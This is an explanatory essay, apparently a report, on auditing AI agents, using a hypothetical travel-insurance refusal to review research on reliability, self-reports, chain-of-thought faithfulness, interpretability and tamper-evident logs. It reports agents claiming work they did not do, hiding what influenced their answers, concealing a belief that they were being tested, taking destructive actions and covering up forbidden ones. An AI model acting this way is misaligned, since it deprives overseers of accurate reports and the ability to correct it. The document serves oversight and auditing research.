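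The physicians preferred the tool-using version's trace in 84.1% of cases. They also ranked the three systems' final outputs by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked 23.9% of the tool-using version's wrong outputs first, compared with 27.4% for the version without tools. They ranked only about 5% of the tool-using version's correct outputs below first, compared with 53% for the version without tools.

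Although the physicians' trust appears well placed, both versions of o3 displayed their reasoning, so the physicians never compared a visible process with a hidden one. The versions differed in what they could do. The one with tools had looked things up and was right in 35% of cases, while the published figures imply about 22% for the one without. The physicians may simply have recognised better answers. The rankings are also hard to interpret as trust, because one output had to come first even if all three were wrong, and ranking an output first does not mean that a physician would have treated a patient based on it.

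The physicians' reasons are more informative than their rankings. In 45% of the cases where they preferred the tool-using trace, the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. Of the 50 traces they rejected, 15 failed because the agent found relevant evidence but misapplied it. A cardiologist can see that mistake, but most patients would see only that the agent had cited a guideline.

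Results across the wider field are just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. The interventions, which included explanations, improved it in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so there is rather little evidence about how professionals would respond.

In the experiments, the more promising formats gave people grounds to question the answer, such as arguments that it might be wrong or a list of what the agent had assumed. The results therefore don't imply that showing people less is safer. For the travel claim, a useful display would show the handler that someone had merged this file, that the limit had changed a week earlier and that there was no approval on record. A language model asked to argue against the refusal could raise these points only if the insurer had recorded them and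 given the model access.

### Trusting a track record

People routinely trust things whose workings they cannot see. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked in the body. Most patients could not follow a surgeon's reasoning and would do better to ask how the surgeon's last two hundred operations went. One view, then, is that trust is well placed when there is evidence that the thing works, and that an agent's inner workings matter mainly to the people who repair it.

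The experiments give this view some support, because checking has costs too. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share *f* of the right ones. If all mistakes cost the same, reviewing beats simply accepting everything only when

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the AI's reasoning traces caught 46% of its wrong answers and rejected 25% of its right ones. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 35% of the time for them to reject more wrong answers than right ones. For people shown arguments for and against, the threshold is about 38%. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time by design. If an agent were wrong in one case in fifty, reviewers like these would do far more harm than good by overruling it.

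That calculation assumes people would judge a more reliable AI the same way, which they might not. It also treats a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful payment. In practice, a handler with doubts can pass a claim to a colleague instead of overturning the decision, so a false alarm does much less harm. Even so, the more reliable the agent, the better a reviewer has to be to improve on it.

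Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the usual measure of an agent's reliability, the average share of tasks it completes, leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by the word. They propose twelve measures in four groups: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm those failures do.

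One of the measures, outcome consistency, works as follows. The researchers run each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a given task, and there are *T* tasks, then:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. If it succeeds in four of the five, it scores only 0.36. For an insurer, a low score would mean that two customers with identical claims might get different decisions.

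Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks and on general tasks that involve web browsing and files. Accuracy rose a great deal from older to newer models, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency stayed low, and many models still did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The researchers used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, so other set-ups or newer models might do better.

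If an agent's stated confidence were reliably higher when it was right than when it was wrong, people could use that confidence to decide when to accept its work, without seeing how the agent produced it. The recent models have generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks. On the general tasks they have not improved noticeably, and some of the newest have become worse.

A track record also gives one figure for a whole class of decisions. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a person who accepts all its decisions will be right 98% of the time too, but won't know which decisions are wrong. Raees and Papangelis would not count that as appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. The average may be good enough for an insurer managing thousands of claims, but a customer whose claim was refused wants to know about that one claim.

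How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. The log has no record of anyone reviewing the refusal before the travel insurer's agent sent it.

Building a track record requires seeing the results of decisions, though not the reasoning, because someone has to find out which decisions were right. That is fairly easy for a surgeon's patients but much harder for refused insurance claims, because the insurer's figures don't distinguish an honest customer who gives up from a fraudster who has been caught. The insurer would have to reinvestigate a random sample of refusals. Even if it checked 300 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still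 be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A track record is a reliable guide only while conditions stay similar. An aspirin tablet has the same contents as last year's, but an agent may have been given a new model, new instructions or a new data source since last week. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents over time because reliability can decline unnoticed as databases and tools change.

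The travel claim shows a weakness in relying on past performance alone. The agent's refusals under the old limit may have been good, but none of them was at a score of 0.81. Its record also presumably came mostly from files that contained one person's data. To know that the agent's record no longer covered this decision, the insurer would have had to track when the limit changed and what was in the file.

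## What an agent's own account and its internal workings reveal

If the insurer asks its claims agent why it refused the €1,840 claim, the agent's answer is a *self-report*, its own written account of what it did. The insurer may also have the reasoning the model wrote before it sent the letter, and the model's developer could measure the activity inside the model. All three are evidence about the refusal, but a language model wrote both the self-report and the reasoning, and only specialists with access to the model can take the measurements.

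### How much of their work agents report

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' self-reports with logs of their tool calls. They used 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in all. A session can leave the agent's stated plan, a log of its tool calls and a closing message to the developer. The surrounding software writes the log, so the researchers could check the plan and closing message against it.

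They used a language model to split each closing message into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. *Omission* is the share of actions left without a match:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so the agents mentioned about one action in eleven. The researchers also gave a model only the closing message and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file or running a command. Its lists averaged 0.20 out of 1 when scored against the real logs, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

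Both figures depend heavily on how long the report is compared with the session. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Because each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one claim, such as "I updated all the test files", truthfully describes twelve edits. Length limits the recovery score in a similar way. A reader who listed four actions, all correct, would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, close to the median score of 0.14. The study therefore shows that agents' reports are very short compared with their work, but not that they are poor summaries.

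An agent's report can reasonably leave out routine steps, because a report that listed every step would duplicate the log and few people would read it. The claims agent could omit that it opened the policy wording, but not that it had no approval for the refusal, which is the most important fact in the case. The omission measure counts every action equally, and it leaves out a missing approval because that is not an action.

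A better measure would give more weight to steps a reader might want to stop or reverse. About 0.3% of the actions in the study looked like commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder, and a developer would probably want to know about nearly all of them. Developers would also want to know what an agent left undone, but only 5.3% of the claims were about that. Another 32% were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed.

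A short report was also only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was just 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

### Reports that drift back to the plan

The researchers' *repair index* measures whether a report resembles the agent's plan more than what the agent did:

repair = (share of the report that fits the plan) − (share of the report that fits the log)

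The share that fits is the largest number of the report's actions that appear in the other list in the same order, divided by the number of actions in the report. Suppose the claims agent had planned to read the file, read the policy wording, get a score, get approval and send a letter. It then did everything except get approval. In its report, it wrote that it had read the file, got a score, got approval and sent the letter. All four of these actions fit the plan, but only three fit the log, so the index is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. (The study used six broad types of action, which would make this example less precise.)

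Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan over the log. But the index rose as agents departed from their plans. The researchers estimated it was about 0.77 higher when an agent carried out none of its planned steps than when it carried out all of them in order. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents kept to their plans, and closer to the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

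Part of this link may come from how the two measures are calculated, because both use the same log. If an agent did little except read files, its log will be a poor match for any varied list of actions, whether from the plan or the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the length of all three records and the link barely weakened, but a long log can still lack variety. They also say that their data cannot explain the drift, and they don't infer any intent to mislead. Whatever the cause, the practical risk for the insurer is that a report is least dependable when the agent did something unplanned, which is also when someone is most likely to ask for one.

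### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also wanted to know how often agents reported things they had not done. When simple matching rules could not settle whether the log supported a claim, they had a language model judge it. To test the model, they had a person judge 99 of the same claims without seeing its verdicts. The model found 66 claims supported and the person found 36. They agreed on only 55. Of the other 44, the model found 37 supported and the person found seven.

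The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents make unsupported claims. The model's figure was 35.3%, but the model was lenient, so the true rate is probably higher. The person's figure of 63 unsupported claims out of 99 can't be used as an estimate either, because the researchers deliberately spread that sample across the judge's different verdicts and left out claims that the rules could settle easily.

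Individual examples are still informative:

| What the agent wrote | What was in the log | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve steps of reading and searching, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |

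An unsupported claim may still be true, because the tests might well have passed if the agent had run them. A claims agent could similarly report that a refusal "complied with company rules" without having checked any rule. The insurer should verify such a statement, and the log would show whether the agent had checked the rules.

Self-reports may become more useful. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes evidence from October 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a technique from April 2026 for training a model to report behaviours it learned in earlier training. But however honest the claims agent was, it could not report the lowered threshold as a change unless someone had told it about the old one.

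### Testing the reasoning written before an answer

Unlike a report written afterwards, the reasoning a model writes before acting becomes part of the text the model works from, so it can affect what happens next. However, *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and stated reasons for using a tool may not determine the outcome and may instead be plausible justifications. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show users what appear to be summaries of the reasoning, as Palod and colleagues note, so the insurer may never see the original.

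Researchers usually test whether written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. They ask it again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

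The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), a block of data attached to the question marks a wrong answer as "peer-reviewed". The models answered correctly without the block and switched to the marked answer when it was there. One model didn't mention where its answer came from, while another, which the researchers had trained with a new method, named the hint.

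*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as suggested answers changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models built to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful. When further training made the models exploit such hints to earn a higher score, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

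Young repeated the test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions in 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged what had influenced their answers ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge that they had followed an earlier answer for the sake of consistency (35.5%). A model's family and training method predicted its overall acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

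These percentages depend on how one judges whether a model has "admitted" a hint. Three automated methods for judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for some hints they agreed hardly more often than chance. The difference between 25% for Claude and 89.9% for the best model in Young's study is far too large for the choice of method to explain, but smaller differences between studies may mean very little.

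### What the customer's letter would leave out

A refused customer sees only the final text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined the reasoning and the final text separately in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. They almost never appeared only in the final text.

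The method probably overstates the gap for some hints. Young searched for words such as "consistent", "pattern" and "source", which can easily appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. But the gap was also large (62.7%) for hints that offered improperly obtained information, where the search words included "stolen" and "leaked", which rarely appear by chance. Cases where the words appeared in neither text are also ambiguous, because a model could have made the same mistake without the hint.

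How often DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale appears to admit hints depends heavily on which text a person can read. It had the highest rate of admitting hints in Young's other study, but in 92.5% of its cases in this one, the hint appeared only in the reasoning. Young suggests that this comes from training that rewards only the final answer, and does not attribute it to deliberate deception. Answers may also leave out the hint because they are much shorter than the reasoning.

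The insurer could run a version of the hint test on its own agent. If the agent stops refusing when the insurer restores the old limit, and its original reasoning cited the limit, that part of the reasoning was probably faithful. But the test works only for influences that someone thinks to vary, and if the reasoning cited only the score and the limit, nobody would have a reason to suspect the merged file.

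Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help people catch bad behaviour even if it does not exactly mirror the model's computation. If a claims agent wrote that it would skip the approval step to save time, the insurer should act on that, even if the agent left out other reasons. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, because models often leave out what influenced them.

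### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that current models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. This is reassuring because a model that cannot control its written reasoning will also have difficulty hiding things from someone who reads it.

By November, OpenAI researchers had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write. Better text prediction and some design changes improve performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other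 models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers based their conclusion on these two abilities, though they call them imperfect stand-ins for what a monitor could catch.

Other evidence from the same period supports this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested new models before release, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

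Developers may be able to counteract this through training. The method in *CRoS* is one attempt. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe another, which rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But reasoning can predict a decision without giving its cause, as when a model writes "I will refuse this claim" and then refuses it. Bakker and Anwar also report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what an investigator needs.

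### Looking inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them through many layers to predict what comes next. People can't understand these lists by reading them, so researchers use indirect methods. One is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect one thing from the activations, such as whether the model will get a task right. If a probe works, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it.

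Young recounts that in 2026 Boppana and colleagues used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding. A claims manager who read such reasoning would see a careful weighing of evidence that had little effect on the outcome.

Researchers can also look for *features*, patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable idea. An *attribution graph* shows how features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to an output. The graph is a hypothesis about causes, which researchers test by turning a feature up or down and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

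Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example of tracing and testing a cause. They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. They then added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce.

Goel and colleagues traced the information through the model and found that features that detect harm interacted with a feature linked to refusing requests. Together, these features reduced the attention that parts of the model gave to the correct answer. When the researchers turned down the refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93%. The model did not seem to be identifying the right answer and deliberately giving the other one, since its original accuracy should then have been close to zero.

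That last step makes this much stronger evidence than a self-report, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. The result is preliminary, though, and they ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It also concerns a one-letter answer from a small model that is now old, whereas a claims agent makes many decisions in a row, each based on a large amount of text.

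### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which produces descriptions that people can read. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original, which pushes the first copy to include useful information.

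The Anthropic researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model apparently believed that someone was testing it but did not say so, which a person reading only its reasoning would have missed. They confirmed the findings with other methods.

The descriptions are still text from a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The descriptions can contain false claims, as the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out, so an auditor would need independent evidence before relying on one. The commentary also warns developers against rewarding a model for having harmless-looking descriptions, because the model might learn to produce them and the method would lose its value for audits.

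In the travel case, the method might help show whether the model detected that the file contained two people's records, which cannot be determined from the log or the letter. If the model did detect this and carried on, the insurer should instruct the agent to stop when records conflict, and check that it does. If it did not, the insurer needs a check on the file before the agent reads it. No measurement of the model would reveal the merge, the lowered threshold or the missing approval, because all three lie outside it.

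### How far these methods reach on long runs

In a long run, the information that decided an action may have entered many steps earlier. One approach is to work backwards from a single action. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) breaks an agent's history into parts, such as the user's request, each tool result and each retrieved memory, and estimates how much each part contributed to the action. For the refusal, a good method should pick out the score of 0.81 and the limit of 0.75. It would correctly identify the score as the reason, but it would not show that the score was wrong.

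*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applies probes to a model's activations at successive steps of a run to test whether the activations differ between runs heading for success and runs heading for failure. If they do, a warning based on the probes could prompt a person to step in early, but it would not by itself explain why the run was failing.

It is hard to say which method best traces an action to its causes. According to *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), researchers cannot yet compare the methods consistently across different agents and kinds of run. The paper proposes a shared benchmark for doing so, which suggests that the work is still at an early stage.

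Developers are nevertheless already using internal evidence to investigate agents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, its June 2026 report on the model's safety tests, describes the model occasionally taking reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Measurements of the model's internals indicated that it was "aware" at the time that these actions crossed a line. "Aware" here refers to what researchers could detect in the model's activations and need not imply consciousness. Such evidence helps developers distinguish a misunderstanding from a known violation, which need different remedies.

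In December, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. The team now focuses on nearer-term safety work, including investigations of real incidents in which AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation drove the decision.

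An insurer that rents a model from another company cannot do this work, because it has no access to the activations. It would have to ask the developer or use a model it can run on its own computers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and versions of their tool for popular open models. Even then, an investigator who had not saved the activations would need to reproduce them by running the original text, including the merged records, through the same version of the model.

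## What a record must contain before a decision can be audited

Anyone who later investigates the refusal can use only the records kept at the time. Chan proposes three sources of visibility, which contribute to those records in different ways.

An *agent identifier* can be as simple as a line in the header of a request to another company's software. It could also come with what Chan calls an agent card, which describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and firms behind it. If the claims agent's request to the scoring vendor carried an identifier, the vendor could later find that request among thousands of others.

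*Real-time monitoring* can stop an action as well as flag it. Because it must act immediately, it works best with clear rules. For example, it could hold every refusal above €1,500 until a person approves it. Monitoring does not require storing the agent's activity, which appeals to business customers worried about confidentiality. But if the insurer's monitor had held the letter, obtained approval and kept no record, it would have given an auditor no additional evidence.

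The company that runs an agent can keep *activity logs* of all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests it receives. More detailed logs cost more, take more expertise to read and expose more personal data. Chan describes these trade-offs but doesn't settle how much detail a log needs.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues approach the question from the other end. They start with the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach, and work out what evidence it requires:

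V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action being examined, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection that makes the evidence trustworthy.

A log's record of the *action* can be measured by its coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the log keeps for those actions. Suppose an auditor needs four details about a request for a fraud score: what the agent sent, which version of the scoring model it used, what score came back, and when. A log with only the score and the time would have a fidelity of 2/4 for that action. A log that contained only "tool called" for every action would have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity.

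The *context* includes retries, approvals and handovers. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. Someone who saw only the final email in the log could not tell whether the agent had followed the rules or worked around them. The researchers measure the share of phases that the log shows and how much activity the missing ones contained, because a missing phase could contain one step or a thousand.

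To judge *compliance*, an auditor needs every fact that the rule depends on. If one is missing, it may be impossible to tell whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues also measure the delay between a violation and when someone could first establish it from the record. To trace *responsibility*, the auditor needs the chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person or firm that started it. The measures are the share of actions with a complete chain and the average length of chain that the auditor can recover. *Integrity* has four levels, and the time it takes to check the whole log is measured separately.

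For the travel claim, an auditor could fill in the verdict like this:

| Part | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Action | The agent refused a claim for €1,840 |
| Context | The agent had a score of 0.81 and applied a limit of 0.75; nothing shows whether there was an approval step |
| Compliance | Undecidable for the rule on refusals above €1,500 |
| Responsibility | The claims agent sent the letter; nobody can tell who approved it, if anyone did |
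| Integrity | Depends on how the insurer stores its log |

An organisation sets a threshold for each of the main measures, and a run counts as auditable if it meets every threshold. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them. Averages could also hide the most important gaps. Coverage counts every relevant action equally, so a log could include 99% of them and still leave out every approval.

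### Why five, and what they leave out

The paper argues that five conditions are enough because each part of the verdict requires one condition, and any of them can fail while the others hold. It suggests that any proposed sixth condition would either be covered already or be a limit on how organisations collect evidence. Timeliness, for example, counts as part of compliance because the paper already measures the delay in detecting a violation. Privacy limits what an organisation may record, but it isn't part of the verdict.

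The argument depends on having chosen the right verdict first, and the researchers acknowledge having no formal proof that the list is complete. The travel case suggests a gap. Suppose a manager had approved the refusal without noticing the merged file, and a well-protected log recorded the approval. The auditor could fill in all five parts, and the verdict on the approval rule would be "comply", even though the insurer had refused the claim because of another customer's records.

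Nian and colleagues could reply that the insurer should have a rule limiting each file to one person's data, and should log enough to check it. That would fit their framework, but someone has to think of the rule first. An audit against stated policies can detect when an agent breaks a rule, but may miss a mistake that no rule covers.

### Five actions, or five out of six

The insurer's log contains five actions. The agent read the customer's file, retrieved the policy wording, obtained a fraud score, applied the limit and sent the refusal. Coverage depends on whether the missing approval step took place:

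coverage = (relevant actions in the log) / (relevant actions that took place)

Coverage is 5/5 if the agent never sought approval, but 5/6, or 83%, if it did, because seeking approval would be a sixth action. Nobody can tell from the log alone which figure is correct, because the denominator counts every action the agent took, including any the log missed.

A high coverage score does not show that the agent behaved well. Coverage of 5/5 would mean that the agent broke the approval rule and that the insurer had a complete record of what it did. Coverage of 5/6 would leave open whether a person approved the refusal, or said no and the agent sent the letter anyway.

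Nian and colleagues recognise this problem in their own measure, which does not distinguish a phase of a run that never happened from one that left no record. They suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase. The insurer's software could write "approval check started" and "approval check finished" for every refusal, with the result, even when the sum was too small to need approval. A refusal without these entries would then show that something had gone wrong, but not whether the check or the logging had failed.

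A second source of evidence could settle that. The design paper *Mandato* (2026) includes a plan to test a log against calls that the receiving systems observe independently. The testers would restart the logging software and cut off the service that makes decisions, then treat any call missing from the log as a defect. The insurer could run a similar check if requests for approval go through its email or case-management system. A request there with no matching log entry would mean 5/6. Finding no such request would make 5/5 more likely, though someone could have approved the refusal by telephone.

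### Protecting the log from changes

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels:

- **None.** Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Append-only.** The system accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- **Hash-chained.** Each entry contains a code calculated from the one before it, so a change breaks the chain.
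- **Signed.** The system also adds digital signatures that outsiders can check.

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code, and finding other data with the same code is not practically possible. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a log in which each entry's hash depends on both its own content and the previous hash:

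hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard method for calculating hashes. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". Three entries from the travel case might look like this, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received fraud score of 0.81 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Applied limit of 0.75 | 7c1e | b40d |
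| 3 | Sent refusal | b40d | 29fa |

Suppose an employee changes the score in entry 1 to 0.91 to make the refusal look justified under the old limit of 0.85. The hash of entry 1 is now different, perhaps 58d3, but entry 2 still contains the original hash, 7c1e. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, because entry 3 contains its hash.

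An employee who can rewrite the whole log can change the score without breaking the chain by recalculating all three hashes. They can also delete entry 3 without being detected, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but that holds only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the latest hash from another source.

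The logging system signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them, so an employee without the secret key can no longer rewrite the entries convincingly. But signatures are not enough when the insurer itself is under suspicion, because it controls the key and could rewrite the log and sign it again. The insurer could rule this out by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, one of the options that Ojewale and colleagues mention. An auditor could then also detect entries missing from the end of the log, provided they were recorded before the last hash was sent.

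### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. If the claims agent wrote "approval obtained" without asking anyone, the system would sign that entry like any other. The score of 0.81 could have a valid signature from the vendor and still come from two people's records.

The same limit applies to signed information about the agents themselves. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes that when an agent contacts another organisation, it should send a signed report of the model, tools and instructions it is using. The receiving organisation compares this with an approved list. In a simulation, a simpler version of this check caught every case where someone had swapped the model, and none of the other defences caught any. But the report comes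 from the computer that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that computer can send a false report with a valid signature.

A signature also does not show that the log is complete. The insurer could sign all five entries, and coverage could still be 5/5 or 5/6. Signing the log late does not help much, as Nian and colleagues point out, because a new signature cannot show that nobody changed the entries before then. If the insurer signs its log after the customer complains, the signature cannot rule out changes made in the weeks between the refusal and the complaint.

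Protecting privacy can also make a log less useful. Nguyen and Husain store a hash of the information that an agent passes to a tool, which lets people check the log without reading private data. If the insurer stored only a hash of the customer's file and a clerk later separated the merged records, an auditor could show that the file had changed since the refusal but not what had been in it. A full copy would reveal the merge, but it would also put the other customer's records in the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records that fewer people can open.

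### Changes made before the run

Even a perfect execution trace of this claim would begin when the agent started work on it. Someone had lowered the limit from 0.85 to 0.75 a week earlier, so the trace would show only 0.75. To find the change, the auditor also needs a history of the system.

Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail for this kind of history. It covers a language model from the choice of training data through testing and release to later incidents, and it includes changes to the settings. It also puts human decisions in the same log as technical events. When someone approves a release or waives a normal requirement, the log records who decided and why, what the decision covers, any conditions, and the supporting documents. An organisation can require an approval entry before each release, and the insurer could require one before each change to the fraud limit.

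This design tracks a model over its lifetime but, as Nian and colleagues point out, leaves out much of what an agent does during a run, such as calling tools, retrying and passing work to other agents. The insurer would need linked records of both. If every refusal included the version number of the settings in force, the auditor could see when the limit changed, who authorised the change and which customers had been refused since.

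As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, the order of events still does not prove that one caused another. The audit trail would show that the limit fell and that the agent refused this claim a week later. The insurer can tell whether that change mattered by comparing 0.81 with the old and new limits. But if someone had reworded the agent's instructions instead, the insurer would have to run the claim again with the old wording, probably several times.

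Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that developers could add such a trail without much work. Their examples, a bank's mortgage assistant and a program that drafts doctors' notes, are invented. They did not test whether the trail helps auditors reach better conclusions, and they recommend future research on how auditors use it.

### What the records cost

Keeping better records need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program some of them developed, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

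The 8.3 milliseconds includes the interception and the rule check, and writing the record probably takes only a small part of it. In tests of another system, *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took about 0.022 milliseconds per event. A third prototype, *Proof of Execution* (2026), added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, including 0.8 milliseconds to seal the record. The tests used different computers and tasks, but all three suggest that the delay from a protected log is too small to justify going without one.

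False alarms could be a bigger problem. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If an agent made five calls per claim and the errors were independent, about 6% of claims would include at least one false alarm. An insurer that sent each of these claims to a person would need staff to handle them, though it could instead keep the logging and use fewer blocking rules.

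### How poor today's records are

Nian and colleagues also argue that most current agents are far from auditable. They report that an automated scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. Nearly two-thirds of the 617 concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability, because a project could have a dangerous tool and still keep an excellent record of every time an agent used it. Nian and colleagues reply that insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is reasonable, but the scan did not measure the records.

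It would also be unwise to treat the 617 findings as a count of real faults. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence group. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classified 615 of them as likely false positives. The false-positive rate may well be lower for the six projects. One of the six is a benchmark for testing agents and another simulates human behaviour, so they may have little in common with the software an insurer would buy.

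Only ten of the thirty products in the index by Staufer and colleagues showed detailed action traces. Nian and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found just two approaches with any protection against tampering. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system, and all three tools behind their own evidence come from members of their group.

### What regulators and governments expect

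Official guidance increasingly treats such records as a basic requirement. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than a hundred contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society agreed on ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which they define as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards.

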